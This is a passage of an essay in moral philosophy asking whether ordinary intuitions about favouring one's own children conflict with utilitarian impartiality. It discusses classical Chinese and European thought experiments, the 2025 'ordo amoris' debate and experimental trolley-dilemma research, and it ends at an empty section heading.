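# Are ordinary moral intuitions utilitarian? Partiality toward children and the demands of impartial ethics

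## What "utilitarian" means, and what ordinary morality adds

Utilitarianism is the view that each person ought always to do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many of its opponents appeal to what ordinary people think, and their favourite example is parents. Most parents spend far more on their own children than on other people's, even though some of those children need the money more, and hardly anyone blames them for it.

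Philosophers use "partiality" to mean giving extra weight to oneself or to people with whom one has a special relationship. They use "common-sense morality" to mean the moral judgements most people make before studying any ethical theory. Philosophers disagree about whether common-sense morality conflicts with utilitarianism (Sidgwick thought common sense was unconsciously utilitarian) and about which should give way if it does. Progress on either question requires first clarifying what "utilitarian" means, because the word covers several claims.

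### The parts of utilitarianism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven separate claims that the classic utilitarians accepted together. Five of them, lightly regrouped, are enough to compare utilitarianism with ordinary morality.

The most basic part of utilitarianism is consequentialism, the claim that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are, judged impersonally. On this view a promise has no weight of its own, and breaking it is wrong only if that makes things go worse, for instance by upsetting the person who relied on it. Consequentialism alone does not specify which outcomes are good. Even someone who thought the best world was the one with the most goats in Texas could accept it, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

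Utilitarians therefore add the claim that only well-being makes outcomes good. Bentham took well-being to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Other utilitarians identify it with getting what one wants. Critics of the claim hold that knowledge, beauty or friendship matter whether or not they make anyone's life better.

Utilitarians also aggregate, meaning they add up benefits and harms across people. They compare totals rather than the number of people affected, so a heavy loss to a few can outweigh a small gain to many. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" gets this slightly wrong. Aggregation also implies that small gains can outweigh a heavy loss if enough people receive them. On this view, curing enough people's mild headaches is worth more than saving one life, a conclusion many philosophers refuse to accept.

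The fourth claim is impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. My child's fever is no worse than yours.

Last, strict utilitarianism requires people to do the most good they can. If a woman could save a thousand people by making a terrible sacrifice, but saves 999 by making a slightly smaller one, she has acted wrongly on this view. Many modern utilitarians find that absurd. Some say people need only do enough good, and others give up the sharp line between right and wrong and speak only of better and worse acts.

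A person can hold some of these claims without the rest. An egoist may care only about outcomes and always pick the best one, but count only their own good. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) describe someone who shares the utilitarian goal of promoting everyone's well-being impartially but will not kill or lie to achieve it. Their two-dimensional model of utilitarian thinking grows out of this observation. They also warn against calling people utilitarian just for agreeing that preventing suffering is good and that, other things equal, saving more lives is better than saving fewer, since nearly everyone agrees with both.

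On the less contested parts of utilitarianism, Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that most people think a world with more happiness and less suffering is better, but also value beauty, wisdom and biodiversity for their own sake. Other things equal, people prefer more total well-being, but they will often accept a smaller total if it is more evenly spread. It therefore makes more sense to ask which utilitarian claims people accept, and how far, than to ask whether they are utilitarians.

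### Constraints, options and special obligations

Doing good matters in common-sense morality, but on the usual account, three other kinds of consideration can compete with doing the most good. McNaughton and Rawling set them out clearly in *Deontology*.

A constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as killing, even when they would produce more good. The standard illustration is a surgeon with five dying patients, each needing a different organ, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. If nobody will ever find out, killing the visitor for the organs seems to leave the world better off by four lives. Most people find the idea abominable. People who accept constraints disagree about whether they are absolute or can be broken to avert a catastrophe.

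An option is a permission not to do what would be best overall, usually because doing it would require a sacrifice from the agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man with dirty but serviceable shoes spends $100 on a new pair, when giving that money to charity would have saved a life. Giving the money would have been better, but to most people it seems supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

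A special obligation is a duty owed to particular people and not to everyone, such as the duties created by promises, friendship and parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes a case in which I can provide a friend with some amount of good, or a stranger with one unit more, and my choice will have no further effects on my character, the friendship or anyone else. A consequentialist must favour the stranger, but common-sense morality treats the friendship as a reason in itself, and one extra unit of good is not enough to outweigh it.

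The case is artificial because in ordinary life a utilitarian has good grounds for telling parents to look after their own children, since parents know what their children need and are keen to provide it. But this makes the duty to one's child a means to the general good, and the duty lapses whenever it stops serving that good. McNaughton and Rawling suppose instead that parental care is itself among the things worth promoting. Everyone then shares the aim of having as much parental care as possible, and I ought to neglect my own children if that would somehow lead other parents to do more for theirs. Special obligations, by contrast, give each parent a separate aim, which is to care for their own children. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they refer back to the person who has them. Constraints are also agent-relative. If I could stop you killing two innocent people only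 by killing one myself, a constraint would forbid me to do it, even though more people would be killed as a result.

As with the parts of utilitarianism, one can accept some of the three additions without the others. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, accepted special obligations and constraints but no options. Samuel Scheffler has defended options alone. McNaughton and Rawling lean towards special obligations and options and doubt that there are constraints. Evidence for one of the three is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, we can't infer from someone's refusal to cut up the hospital visitor that they think parents have special obligations to their children.

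### One sum of money, two views

Suppose a mother has enough spare money to pay for a year of piano lessons, which her daughter wants. She could instead give the money to a charity that would use it to protect several children in another country from malaria.

A utilitarian compares the total good that each choice would do. Buying the lessons would let the daughter enjoy playing and keep her skill, give her mother the pleasure of hearing her, and avoid any disappointment or coolness that would follow a refusal. Giving the money away would prevent fevers and lower the risk of death. Suppose that giving it away would do more good than buying the lessons, and that no other use of the money would do better. Then, on the utilitarian view, the mother must give the money away, and buying the lessons is wrong.

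Of the five claims, impartiality and the requirement to do the best are the ones that matter to that verdict. Aggregation is almost irrelevant, because even a single child spared a severe bout of malaria gains more than the daughter would from the piano, so there is no need to add up the gains to several children. Treating musical accomplishment as valuable in itself could add a little to the daughter's side, but hardly enough to change the verdict. The lessons may be good enough if we aren't required to do the best, and if we give up impartiality, the verdict depends on how much extra the daughter counts.

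A utilitarian gives the money away whenever the strangers' total gain is greater than the daughter's. A partial parent, who multiplies her own child's gain by some weight, gives it away only when the strangers' total gain is greater than that weighted gain. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Smith imagines a man called Bloggs, who can give $100 either to his child or to a stranger who would benefit slightly more. Even weak partiality would lead him to choose his child. The gap is wide in the malaria case. If the strangers stand to gain fifty times as much as her daughter, a mother who counts her daughter's gain ten times over will still send the money abroad. A person can therefore judge in favour of the strangers and still be far from impartial.

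Common-sense morality most naturally treats the lessons as an option. The mother may buy them, and people will admire her if she gives the money away instead. Giving the daughter's interests extra weight does not by itself create a range of cases in which both choices are acceptable. If the daughter's gain is larger once weighted, and the mother must still do what is best on that weighted measure, then giving to the charity becomes wrong, which is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this problem for consequentialists who build partiality into their measure of value.

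Some philosophers who accept parental partiality doubt that the option covers piano lessons. In *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, Brighouse and Swift (2009) hold that parents should treat their own children differently from other people's. They defend bedtime stories, even though these give some children an advantage over others, but reject elite private schooling. They also allow that much of what affluent parents spend on their children may be "illegitimate self-indulgence" as long as some people lack what they need to survive.

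If the money were needed for medicine to treat the daughter's serious infection, rather than for piano lessons, the strangers' total gain might still be larger. But a mother who sends the money abroad and leaves the infection untreated seems to have failed her daughter, though she looked admirable when she gave up only the lessons. The question is now what a parent owes her family, and not just what she may keep back for it.

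Constraints don't apply in either version, because neither purchase harms anyone. A constraint would apply if the mother had to steal the money first.

### Asking too much and asking for the wrong thing

Two objections to utilitarianism correspond to these two versions, and people often treat them as one. According to the demandingness objection, utilitarianism is mistaken because it requires too much of people. According to the partiality objection, it requires the wrong thing, because parents ought to put their own children first. *Objections to Consequentialism* (Chappell 2014) separates the two in similar words. Chappell, who defends consequentialism, thinks the demandingness objection is often a mere complaint, given how much worse off the untreated child is than the reluctant donor. He thinks one could reasonably accept or reject the partiality objection.

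The difference matters when a father gladly gives away everything he owns and his son goes without proper meals or a doctor. The father does not miss the money, enjoys being useful and would happily do more, so it is hard to say that morality is too demanding for him. His son still has a grievance. An option protects the agent, who can decline to use it, but the claim to be fed belongs to the child, and his father cannot waive it.

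People can also object to how much utilitarianism demands without appealing to partiality. A woman with no children or close family, for example, can object that it requires her to live on a small part of her salary.

Harcourt, in *Demandingness and Boundaries Between Persons*, makes a related distinction between whose claim to a benefit is stronger and what sacrifices people may ask of us. His example is birthday presents. A utilitarian may approve of them up to a point, since children value a present partly because it comes from their own parent. But if the children already have plenty of toys, under utilitarianism the presents should go to children who need them more. The parent's sacrifice can't explain what is wrong with that, because parents like giving their children presents and buying one is often no sacrifice. Harcourt defines a demandingness objection broadly, as the objection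 that a theory makes some demand we have no obligation to meet. That definition would also cover the partiality objection, so the narrower sense, that a theory requires too much, is more useful here.

Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, sorts the possible views by whether partiality is permitted, required, both or neither. If it is only ever permitted, a parent who picks the impartially best act never does wrong, so the happily generous father has done nothing wrong. If it is sometimes required, he may have. Lange thinks most people accept both permissions and requirements. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article defending utilitarianism, concedes that many people would think it "outright wrong" for a parent not to prioritise their own children's needs. That concession is some evidence that Lange is right, but these are philosophers describing what other people think, and they could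 be mistaken.

Common-sense morality is not simply more lenient than utilitarianism. On Lange's account, special obligations are more demanding than duties to strangers. A parent might have to risk death to save their child from a river, though nobody would have to take the same risk for a stranger.

### What people think and whether they are right

Surveys and experiments can help answer the descriptive question of whether people judge as utilitarians do. But counting how many people do so can't settle the normative question of whether they should. Nearly everyone might favour their own children and be wrong to do so, as most people have been wrong about other things.

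The two questions are connected because philosophers routinely use moral intuitions as evidence for or against theories. An intuition here is a judgement about a case or principle that seems true without being inferred from something else. If an intuition proves to be rare or to come from an unreliable source, the arguments built on it get weaker. Caviola and Greene conclude that psychology cannot show utilitarianism to be correct but can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against it. Human limits may also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* points out that one might dismiss a theory that asks for motives people cannot have, but that people's falling short of a standard does not by itself refute the standard.

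A utilitarian can respond to evidence of widespread partiality in two ways, which McNaughton and Rawling call defiant and conformist. The defiant utilitarian says that ordinary morality is confused and ought to change. The conformist says that ordinary people tend to produce the best results by following ordinary morality. The conformist's reply complicates survey design, because a person who agrees that parents should put their own children first may believe in a special obligation or may just think the arrangement works well for everybody. Only a question that rules out side effects, as the case of the friend and the stranger does, can distinguish between these two reasons.

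The wording of the question also matters, because some studies ask what is right, others what is permitted, and others what the respondent would do. The mother with the piano money could say, without contradicting herself, that giving to the charity is right, that buying the lessons is permitted, and that she would buy the lessons. A researcher who recorded only her first answer would take her for a utilitarian, one who recorded only the second would find an option, and one who recorded only the third would learn what she expects to do, which might be less than she thinks she ought to do. To find out whether she believes in a special obligation, a researcher would have to ask her whether it would be wrong to give the money to the strangers.

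Asking people directly which theory they accept also works badly. Kahane and colleagues note that promoting everyone's happiness sounds attractive in the abstract, but many who like the idea recoil once they see what it implies in particular cases. People who endorse utilitarian principles also do not tend to reject the opposing ones. Most of the evidence therefore consists of judgements about particular cases, many of them invented by philosophers.

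## Philosophers' cases about saving one's own family

A thought experiment works like a controlled comparison. Its inventor describes two options that differ in one respect and asks which to choose. If people judge differently when a stranger in the story is replaced by the chooser's mother, the relationship presumably made the difference, and anyone whose theory gives relationships no weight has to explain the judgement away or accept that it conflicts with the theory. But the inference weakens if other details change too, as they do in some famous cases about families.

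### Mozi's traveller and Mencius's nephew

Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BCE, was the first systematic critic of the Confucians, who taught that people should care more for their families than for others. He proposed *jian ai*, usually translated as "universal love" or "impartial caring". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mencius*, scholars generally read Mozi as an impartial consequentialist, but the goods he wanted to increase were wealth, population and social order. He was therefore not quite a utilitarian.

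Mozi's best-known case is in *兼愛下* (Chinese Text Project), the chapter that W. P. Mei translates as "Universal Love III". A man in armour is leaving for a war he may not survive and must entrust his family to one of two friends. The partial friend says he cannot care for a friend as he does for himself, and he leaves his friends hungry, cold and, when they die, unburied. The impartial friend treats a friend's parents as his own, and he feeds, clothes and nurses his friends and buries them when they die. Mozi stipulates that both men do what they say. He argues that even someone who objects to universal love would pick the impartial friend, and so would act against his own stated view.

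Most readers will agree that the traveller should choose the impartial friend, but it is hard to see how this choice contradicts partiality. His aim is partial, since he wants the best possible care for his own family, and an impartial guardian may provide it. He can prefer such a guardian without being impartial himself, just as a cheat can prefer honest opponents at cards. Mozi's choice also omits the Confucian who puts family first but would still feed a starving friend. The traveller might do best with a guardian who is partial to his friends, because a strictly impartial one would give the family's grain to any hungrier household. The case gives us a reason not to be callous towards outsiders, but little reason to reject the view that one's own family comes first.

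Mozi also answered the complaint that universal love would make people bad sons. A filial son wants others to treat his parents well, and Mozi argued that he can bring this about by treating their parents well first. He quoted an ode in which someone who throws a peach gets a prune in return. Mozi was predicting that people would reciprocate, and so recommending impartiality as a means to a partial end. A son who helped strangers only to benefit his own parents would have no reason to help those too far away or too ill to return the favour.

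The demands of Mozi's school are easy to exaggerate. Kim (2025), in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, argues that the Mohists gave oneself, one's family and strangers fundamentally equal standing when they calculated benefit to the world. But the "love" they called for amounts to little more than valuing people and wanting to benefit them. Nobody could be expected to benefit everyone equally, so a Mohist could spend most of the day looking after his own parents.

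One Mohist, Yi Zhi, defended something like this in an exchange with Mencius, the leading Confucian of the fourth century BCE. In the Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong I*, Yi says that people should love everyone "without difference of degree", but should practise that love first with their parents. He had given his own parents a lavish funeral, though Mohists disapproved of such funerals as wasteful. Mencius thought this showed that Yi favoured his parents, and asked whether he really believed that a man's affection for his brother's child is merely like his affection for a neighbour's baby.

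This comparison is cleaner than Mozi's because little changes except the kinship. But it draws out a judgement about what people feel, not what they should do. An uncle who loves his nephew more could still think that a single dose of medicine should go to whichever child is sicker. Mencius links feeling to duty through Heaven, the power that both he and the Mohists took to be the source of the right way to live. He says that Heaven gives creatures "one root" and that Yi gives them two. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, the second root is the doctrine of impartial care, which would require people to go against the nature Heaven gave them. Readers who don't believe that Heaven designed human affections need another premise to get from feeling to duty.

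Mencius then describes people in ancient times who threw their dead parents into a ditch. When they passed by and saw foxes and flies eating the bodies, they broke into a sweat and hurried home for baskets and spades. He adds that they did not sweat for the benefit of onlookers. Yi thinks for a moment and concedes, but Mencius's own followers compiled the book, so the account may favor their teacher.

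Mencius is harsher in the Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong II*, where he complains that loving everyone equally fails to acknowledge "the peculiar affection due to a father" and reduces people to the state of beasts. But he thought strangers mattered too. In his most famous thought experiment, he says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not from any wish to please the child's parents or impress the neighbours. Peter Singer's much later argument about charity starts from a similar case, a child drowning in a pond. In the Chinese Text Project's *Jin Xin I*, Mencius says a good person is affectionate to parents, loving to people in general and kind to animals. Concern therefore weakens with distance but does not disappear, though Mencius does not say how fast it weakens.

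### Godwin's fire

More than two thousand years later the English philosopher William Godwin, in *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice* (1793), took Mozi's side with fewer concessions to family feeling. He imagined that François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, was trapped in his burning palace with a chambermaid, and that only one of them could be saved. Fénelon was about to write *Télémaque*, a novel about a prince's education that Godwin believed had improved thousands of readers. Godwin thought few people would hesitate to save the archbishop. He then supposed that the chambermaid was his own wife or mother, and held that this changed nothing. He asked what "magic" there could be in the pronoun "my". He added that the chambermaid herself ought to have preferred Fénelon's life to her own.

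Many readers recoil from Godwin's verdict, but perhaps for different reasons. Some will dislike ranking lives by their usefulness, and would object just as much if the chambermaid were a stranger. Only readers who would save Fénelon over a stranger, but not over their own mother, have shown partiality. Godwin described both versions of the case, which makes it a better experiment than it first appears, but he assumed that readers would agree with him about the unrelated chambermaid.

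The case is also a doubtful test of utilitarianism. A utilitarian gives the archbishop's well-being no more weight than the maid's, and would save him only for the sake of his future readers. If the novel were already at the printer's, the utilitarian argument for saving him would largely disappear. Godwin relies on consequences too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he tied utility so closely to the growth of truth and wisdom that his position looks more like perfectionism, the view that what matters is the development of human excellence.

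The book went through three editions in five years. Starting with the second, published at the end of 1795, Godwin changed the chambermaid to a valet and the relatives to a brother and a father, but he still saved Fénelon. The new version may have given less offence, but it has the same structure, and anyone who thought the mother had a claim to be rescued ought to think the father has one too.

Godwin's view of family affection changed more than his verdict on the case did. He married Mary Wollstonecraft in March 1797, and she died that September after giving birth to their daughter. Some critics see her influence in the third edition of *Political Justice*, published at the end of that year. In the preface to his novel *St Leon* (1799), he wrote that domestic affections were inseparable from human nature and compatible with an active sense of justice, but that he saw no reason to change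 his principle of justice. He later listed three errors in *Political Justice*. According to Thomas's *William Godwin*, one was "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections".

These positions are consistent if affection is a good motive but actions are still judged by whether they are just. A man who saves his father from the fire out of love then has an admirable character but has saved the wrong person, and his love gives his father no claim to be saved first.

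### Williams's husband

In Godwin's case, the world loses a great book if the rescuer acts on affection. Bernard Williams's essay *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) discusses a case with no such loss. A man can save either of two people in equal danger, at no risk to himself, and one of them is his wife. Williams took the example from the American legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought it absurd to insist that the man treat the two equally, perhaps by tossing a coin. Fried then looked for a principle that would justify saving the wife.

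One person dies either way, so a utilitarian has no objection to the husband saving his wife, and may even prefer it because it spares him grief. The case is therefore not a counterexample to what utilitarians say people should do. Williams was objecting to Fried's search for a justification. If the husband is motivated by the thought that this is his wife and also by the thought that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, the second is "one thought too many", and his wife might have hoped that the first would be enough.

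The husband's surplus thought in the example is just that morality allows him to do what he was going to do. He hasn't calculated costs and benefits, so the complaint applies to Kantians as much as to utilitarians, and to anyone else who thinks love must be permitted by an impartial principle.

The case elicits a judgement about the husband's motive, which utilitarians can accept. They can say that their theory explains what makes acts right, that it was never meant to guide a husband's thinking while his wife drowns, and that spouses who stop to consult it will be worse spouses and slower rescuers. Susan Wolf (2012) has suggested that this reply concedes too little, since the thought that he is permitted to save her may be one too many even when he has time to reflect. A wife might reasonably mind learning that her husband had worked out in advance the conditions under which he would be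 allowed to save her.

With only one life on each side, Williams's example leaves the size of the husband's partiality unknown.

### One stranger, two, a hundred, a city

We can find out how much weight a relative gets only by varying the number of strangers. Suppose a father has time for one boat trip before the tide comes in. He can rescue his daughter from one rock or a group of strangers' children from another, and whoever he leaves will drown. The children are all the same age, either rescue is sure to succeed, and he put none of them in danger. If each stranger's life has a weight of one and his daughter's has some greater weight, he should rescue the strangers once their number exceeds that weight.

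| How he counts his daughter | 1 stranger | 2 strangers | 100 strangers | A city of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as anyone (weight 1) | Either | Strangers | Strangers | Strangers |
| Weight 10 | Daughter | Daughter | Strangers | Strangers |
| Weight 1,000 | Daughter | Daughter | Daughter | Strangers |
| Absolute priority | Daughter | Daughter | Daughter | Daughter |

(For the city, imagine a flood gate in place of the boat.)

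We learn little about the weight from a single answer. If the father chooses his daughter over two strangers, her weight is at least two, but it could be any higher number. Lange thinks one may give two units of happiness to an old friend rather than five to a stranger, which implies a weight of at least two and a half for the friend. We can set an upper limit only by finding a number of strangers the father would save instead. If he would let a hundred strangers drown to save his daughter, but not a city of a hundred thousand, her weight is between a hundred and a hundred thousand. He is very partial, but he still gives strangers some weight.

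A father who would let any number of strangers die does not fit this model, because whatever finite weight he gave his daughter, some number of strangers would exceed it. But nobody can ask him about every number, so he may have a finite weight larger than any number he has been asked about. His other choices can help show which is true. If his daughter counts a million times as much as a stranger, and saving a life does ten thousand times as much good as a year of piano lessons, then he should buy her the lessons rather than save ninety-nine strangers. Hardly any parent would defend that. If he would give up the lessons to save one stranger, but would not give up his daughter's life to save a city, no single weight explains both choices. He may believe that a parent must never abandon a child, whatever the harm to others, but that this duty does not extend to hobbies.

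People might also save a daughter rather than a hundred strangers because they deny that the numbers count at all, as some philosophers do. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek said he would toss a coin to decide whether to give a drug to one stranger who needed all of it or to five who needed a fifth each. Someone like Taurek who saves his daughter is refusing to aggregate lives, and may be only mildly partial to her. Researchers can check for this by replacing the daughter on the first rock with an unrelated child. People who then save the hundred do add lives together, so if they save the one child when she is their own, they do so because of the relationship.

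As with the piano lessons, a single weight doesn't allow for options, where either choice is permissible. The father might instead think that he must save his daughter rather than one stranger, may save either her or a hundred strangers, and must save a city rather than her. His view would then need two switching points, one where saving the strangers becomes permissible and another where it becomes required.

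Mencius comes close to the case of the city. In the *Jin Xin I* a disciple asks what the sage-king Shun would have done if his father had committed murder. Mencius answers that the minister of justice would have arrested the father, and that Shun could not have forbidden it. Shun would have thrown away his kingdom like a worn-out sandal, carried his father off in secret to the seashore and lived there happily, forgetting the kingdom. *Ambivalence of Family and Disunity of Virtue* presents Shun as the hero of a radical strand in Mencius's thought, in which family and state are incommensurable, meaning they cannot be compared on a common scale. If that is right, Shun belongs in the bottom row of the table. But Mencius does not say that anyone dies because Shun has gone, and somebody else can presumably rule, so giving family a large but finite weight would produce the same answer. Shun also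 refuses to use his office to protect his father, so there are limits to what he will do for him.

### The order of love in 2025

A dispute of this kind reached the news in late January 2025, during an argument about immigration. US Vice President JD Vance said in a Fox News interview that it was a Christian idea to love your family first, then your neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and only then attend to the rest of the world. When the British writer and former politician Rory Stewart criticised this, Vance replied on X with the Latin phrase *ordo amoris*, "the order of love", which goes back to Augustine. He wrote that denying a hierarchy of obligations "violates basic common sense", and asked whether Stewart, or anyone, really thought he had the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to his own children.

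Pope Francis took up the phrase *ordo amoris* in his letter of 10 February to the American bishops, without naming Vance. He wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests" and that people find the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, on a love "open to all, without exception".

The two men had different cases in mind. Vance's stranger is far away and in no particular trouble, while the man whom the Samaritan helps is lying half dead at the roadside. Someone can put their own children first in Vance's comparison and still stop for the wounded man, as Mencius would have done. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who worked out the order of love in most detail, held that one should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. On this view, closeness is more like one factor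 to weigh against need than a fixed order of priority. Vance's question about children also doesn't settle what people owe their fellow citizens, because a person may owe much more to a daughter than to a foreigner and only slightly more, or no more, to a compatriot they have never met.

### How many people agree?

Vance's "Does anyone?" belongs to an old tradition of predicting what other people would say about such cases. Mencius asked Yi Zhi whether he *really* thought a nephew was like a neighbour's baby. Mozi declared that on the question of the two friends "there are no fools in the world". Godwin was confident that few would hesitate over the unrelated chambermaid. All of them may be right, but none of them had counted how many people agreed.

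Their predictions also conflict. Mozi says five times in one chapter that he cannot understand why people object to universal love when they hear of it, which suggests that many people did object. Godwin spent years explaining his views after readers reacted badly to them. These reactions are reasons to suspect that partiality is widespread, but the evidence comes from books and disputes among educated people, and those who complain about a doctrine are not a representative sample of those who have heard it.

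Philosophers also choose which cases to publish, and a case that divides its first audience is less likely to end up in a textbook than one that makes a theory look absurd. The cases that do end up there involve fires, wars and drowning, where someone must choose between lives quickly and only once. If a mother would save her own child from the sea before two strangers, it doesn't follow that she thinks she may spend her savings on the child's piano lessons. Readers also add details of their own. They may save the daughter because they imagine her calling for her father, or because they doubt that he could reach the other rock in time, even if the author has ruled these things out.

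Still, someone who is certain, after thinking it over, that a father may save his daughter instead of two strangers has a reason to reject strict impartiality, however many people disagree. To find out how many do, researchers have to put the same case to many people who have no theory to defend, giving some the version with a stranger and others the version with a relative.

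## Experiments on killing one to save five, with strangers and with relatives

Most experiments that ask ordinary people to choose between lives involve a runaway trolley. In the switch dilemma, a trolley is about to kill five people on a railway track. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge above the track next to a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley and save the five is to push him into its path, which will kill him.

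The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge case. They wanted to know what a constraint against killing forbids, given that turning the trolley seems permissible and pushing the man does not. As Kahane (2015) points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, they were not arguing about utilitarianism, which they assumed to be false. Psychologists later used the cases to study utilitarian thinking, and many of them call any choice to sacrifice the one "utilitarian". The usual versions involve only strangers, so they bear on constraints and aggregation but not on partiality.

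### How many people would sacrifice a stranger

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered trolley dilemmas. Averaged across countries, 81% of visitors chose to sacrifice one person in the switch dilemma and 51% did so in the footbridge dilemma. In the loop dilemma, where the five survive only because the trolley hits a worker on the other track and his body stops it, 72% did. In every country, visitors were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch dilemma and least willing in the footbridge dilemma.

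The loop dilemma helps to explain why acceptance is lower in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma. In the switch dilemma, the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the worker's death is a side effect. In the loop, the worker's body stops the trolley, so his death looks more like a means, but nobody has to touch him. Acceptance falls by nine points from the switch to the loop and by another 21 from the loop to the footbridge. Pushing someone therefore seems to put people off more than using his death does, though many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop is intended.

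Visitors to a website about moral dilemmas are not a random sample, and 51% is a high share to accept pushing the man off the footbridge. In an earlier survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese respondents would have turned the trolley, but only 39% and 22% would have pushed the man. Awad and colleagues mention evidence that people born after 1990 accept the push more often than older people do, and they say that other features of their sample may also have raised the figure. They also found that people were less willing to sacrifice anyone in countries where friends are hard to replace, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice people makes a good impression.

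Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, ran a similar project through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries and asked how morally acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9, so their results can't be compared with the 81%. People in every region rated the killing as less acceptable if the agent had to use physical force, by about 0.6 points in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in Southern ones. Bago and colleagues left four fifths of their participants out of the main analysis, many of them because they already knew the dilemmas, but the effect of force remained when they included everyone. Force lowered the ratings more when the death was a means of saving the five, although the evidence for this was strong only in the West.

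In a smaller study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act, and to estimate how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. Average answers ranged from 25 to 62 in the English group and from 20 to 55 in the Chinese group, depending on the dilemma and the question. The Chinese participants were less inclined to act in the switch dilemma, but the groups hardly differed on the footbridge dilemma. Both groups thought other people would accept the sacrifice more readily than they themselves would carry it out.

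When researchers ask people what they themselves find acceptable, the gap between acting and approving usually runs the other way, with more people saying they would sacrifice the one than approving of it. *Hamilton vs. Kant* (Kurzban and colleagues, 2012) found that, averaged over the switch and footbridge dilemmas, 52.5% of participants said they would sacrifice the one, but 65.7% said that doing so would be wrong. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have said they would do something they considered wrong. A "yes" to the question "Would you flip the switch?" is therefore not always a moral judgement.

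People do not always predict their own behavior correctly. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, describe an experiment in which participants believed that five caged mice would get a painful but harmless electric shock unless they pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. Only 16% let the five mice take the shock, while 34% of those who only read a description of the situation said they would. Participants' survey answers about hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the real mice.

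### Emotion against calculation

The best-known explanation of why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently is the dual-process account, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues developed from 2001 onwards. On this account, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an immediate emotional reaction against doing it, while the thought of moving a lever does not. A slower, more deliberate process compares the harms and benefits, and favours saving the five. People approve of the push when this slower process overrides the emotional reaction.

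Greene's team scanned people's brains as they judged dilemmas and found that dilemmas involving up-close harm produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion. People also took longer to approve of such harm than to reject it, as one would expect if approval meant overcoming a first reaction. In further support, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in emotional responses, approved of pushing the man more often than healthy people did.

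The claim about speed has not held up well. Quinlan and Cohen report that the slow approvals came largely from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone gave the same answer, and that the pattern vanished when other researchers removed them. In another experiment, participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then a second after thinking it over. About 74% of the pairs of answers favoured saving more people both times, and only 11% moved from refusing the sacrifice to accepting it. So when participants' final choice was to save more people, they had usually chosen that at once, before they had time to overrule an intuition against it.

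If calculation takes effort, distracting or hurrying people should make them less willing to sacrifice the one. Greene's team had participants watch for the digit 5 in a moving stream of numbers while they judged. This slowed their approvals but did not make them less frequent. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve similar studies that found the predicted fall in approval and ten that did not. A later experiment with over 1,400 participants found no effect of distraction or time pressure.

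Patil and colleagues compared individuals across eight studies with 4,204 participants. Those who were better at reasoning, or more inclined to do it, were more likely to favour sacrificing one person to save a greater number, and this was not because they were less bothered by doing harm. This is probably the best behavioural evidence that deliberation influences these answers, but it is correlational. Greene now accepts that neither answer is reliably faster, but still holds that they come from different processes. Quinlan and Cohen think the evidence doesn't establish that the processes differ, because researchers usually label an answer "utilitarian" beforehand and then treat the answer itself as proof of utilitarian reasoning.

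It is also unclear what people are doing when they deliberate about these dilemmas. It takes little thought to see that five is more than one, and a committed utilitarian would find the footbridge case easy. In an earlier paper, *On the Wrong Track* (2012), Kahane suggested that people who think hard about such dilemmas are weighing moral reasons against each other, which a utilitarian has no need to do. Nor does more thought always lead people to favour saving the five. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

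### Does saving the five make someone a utilitarian?

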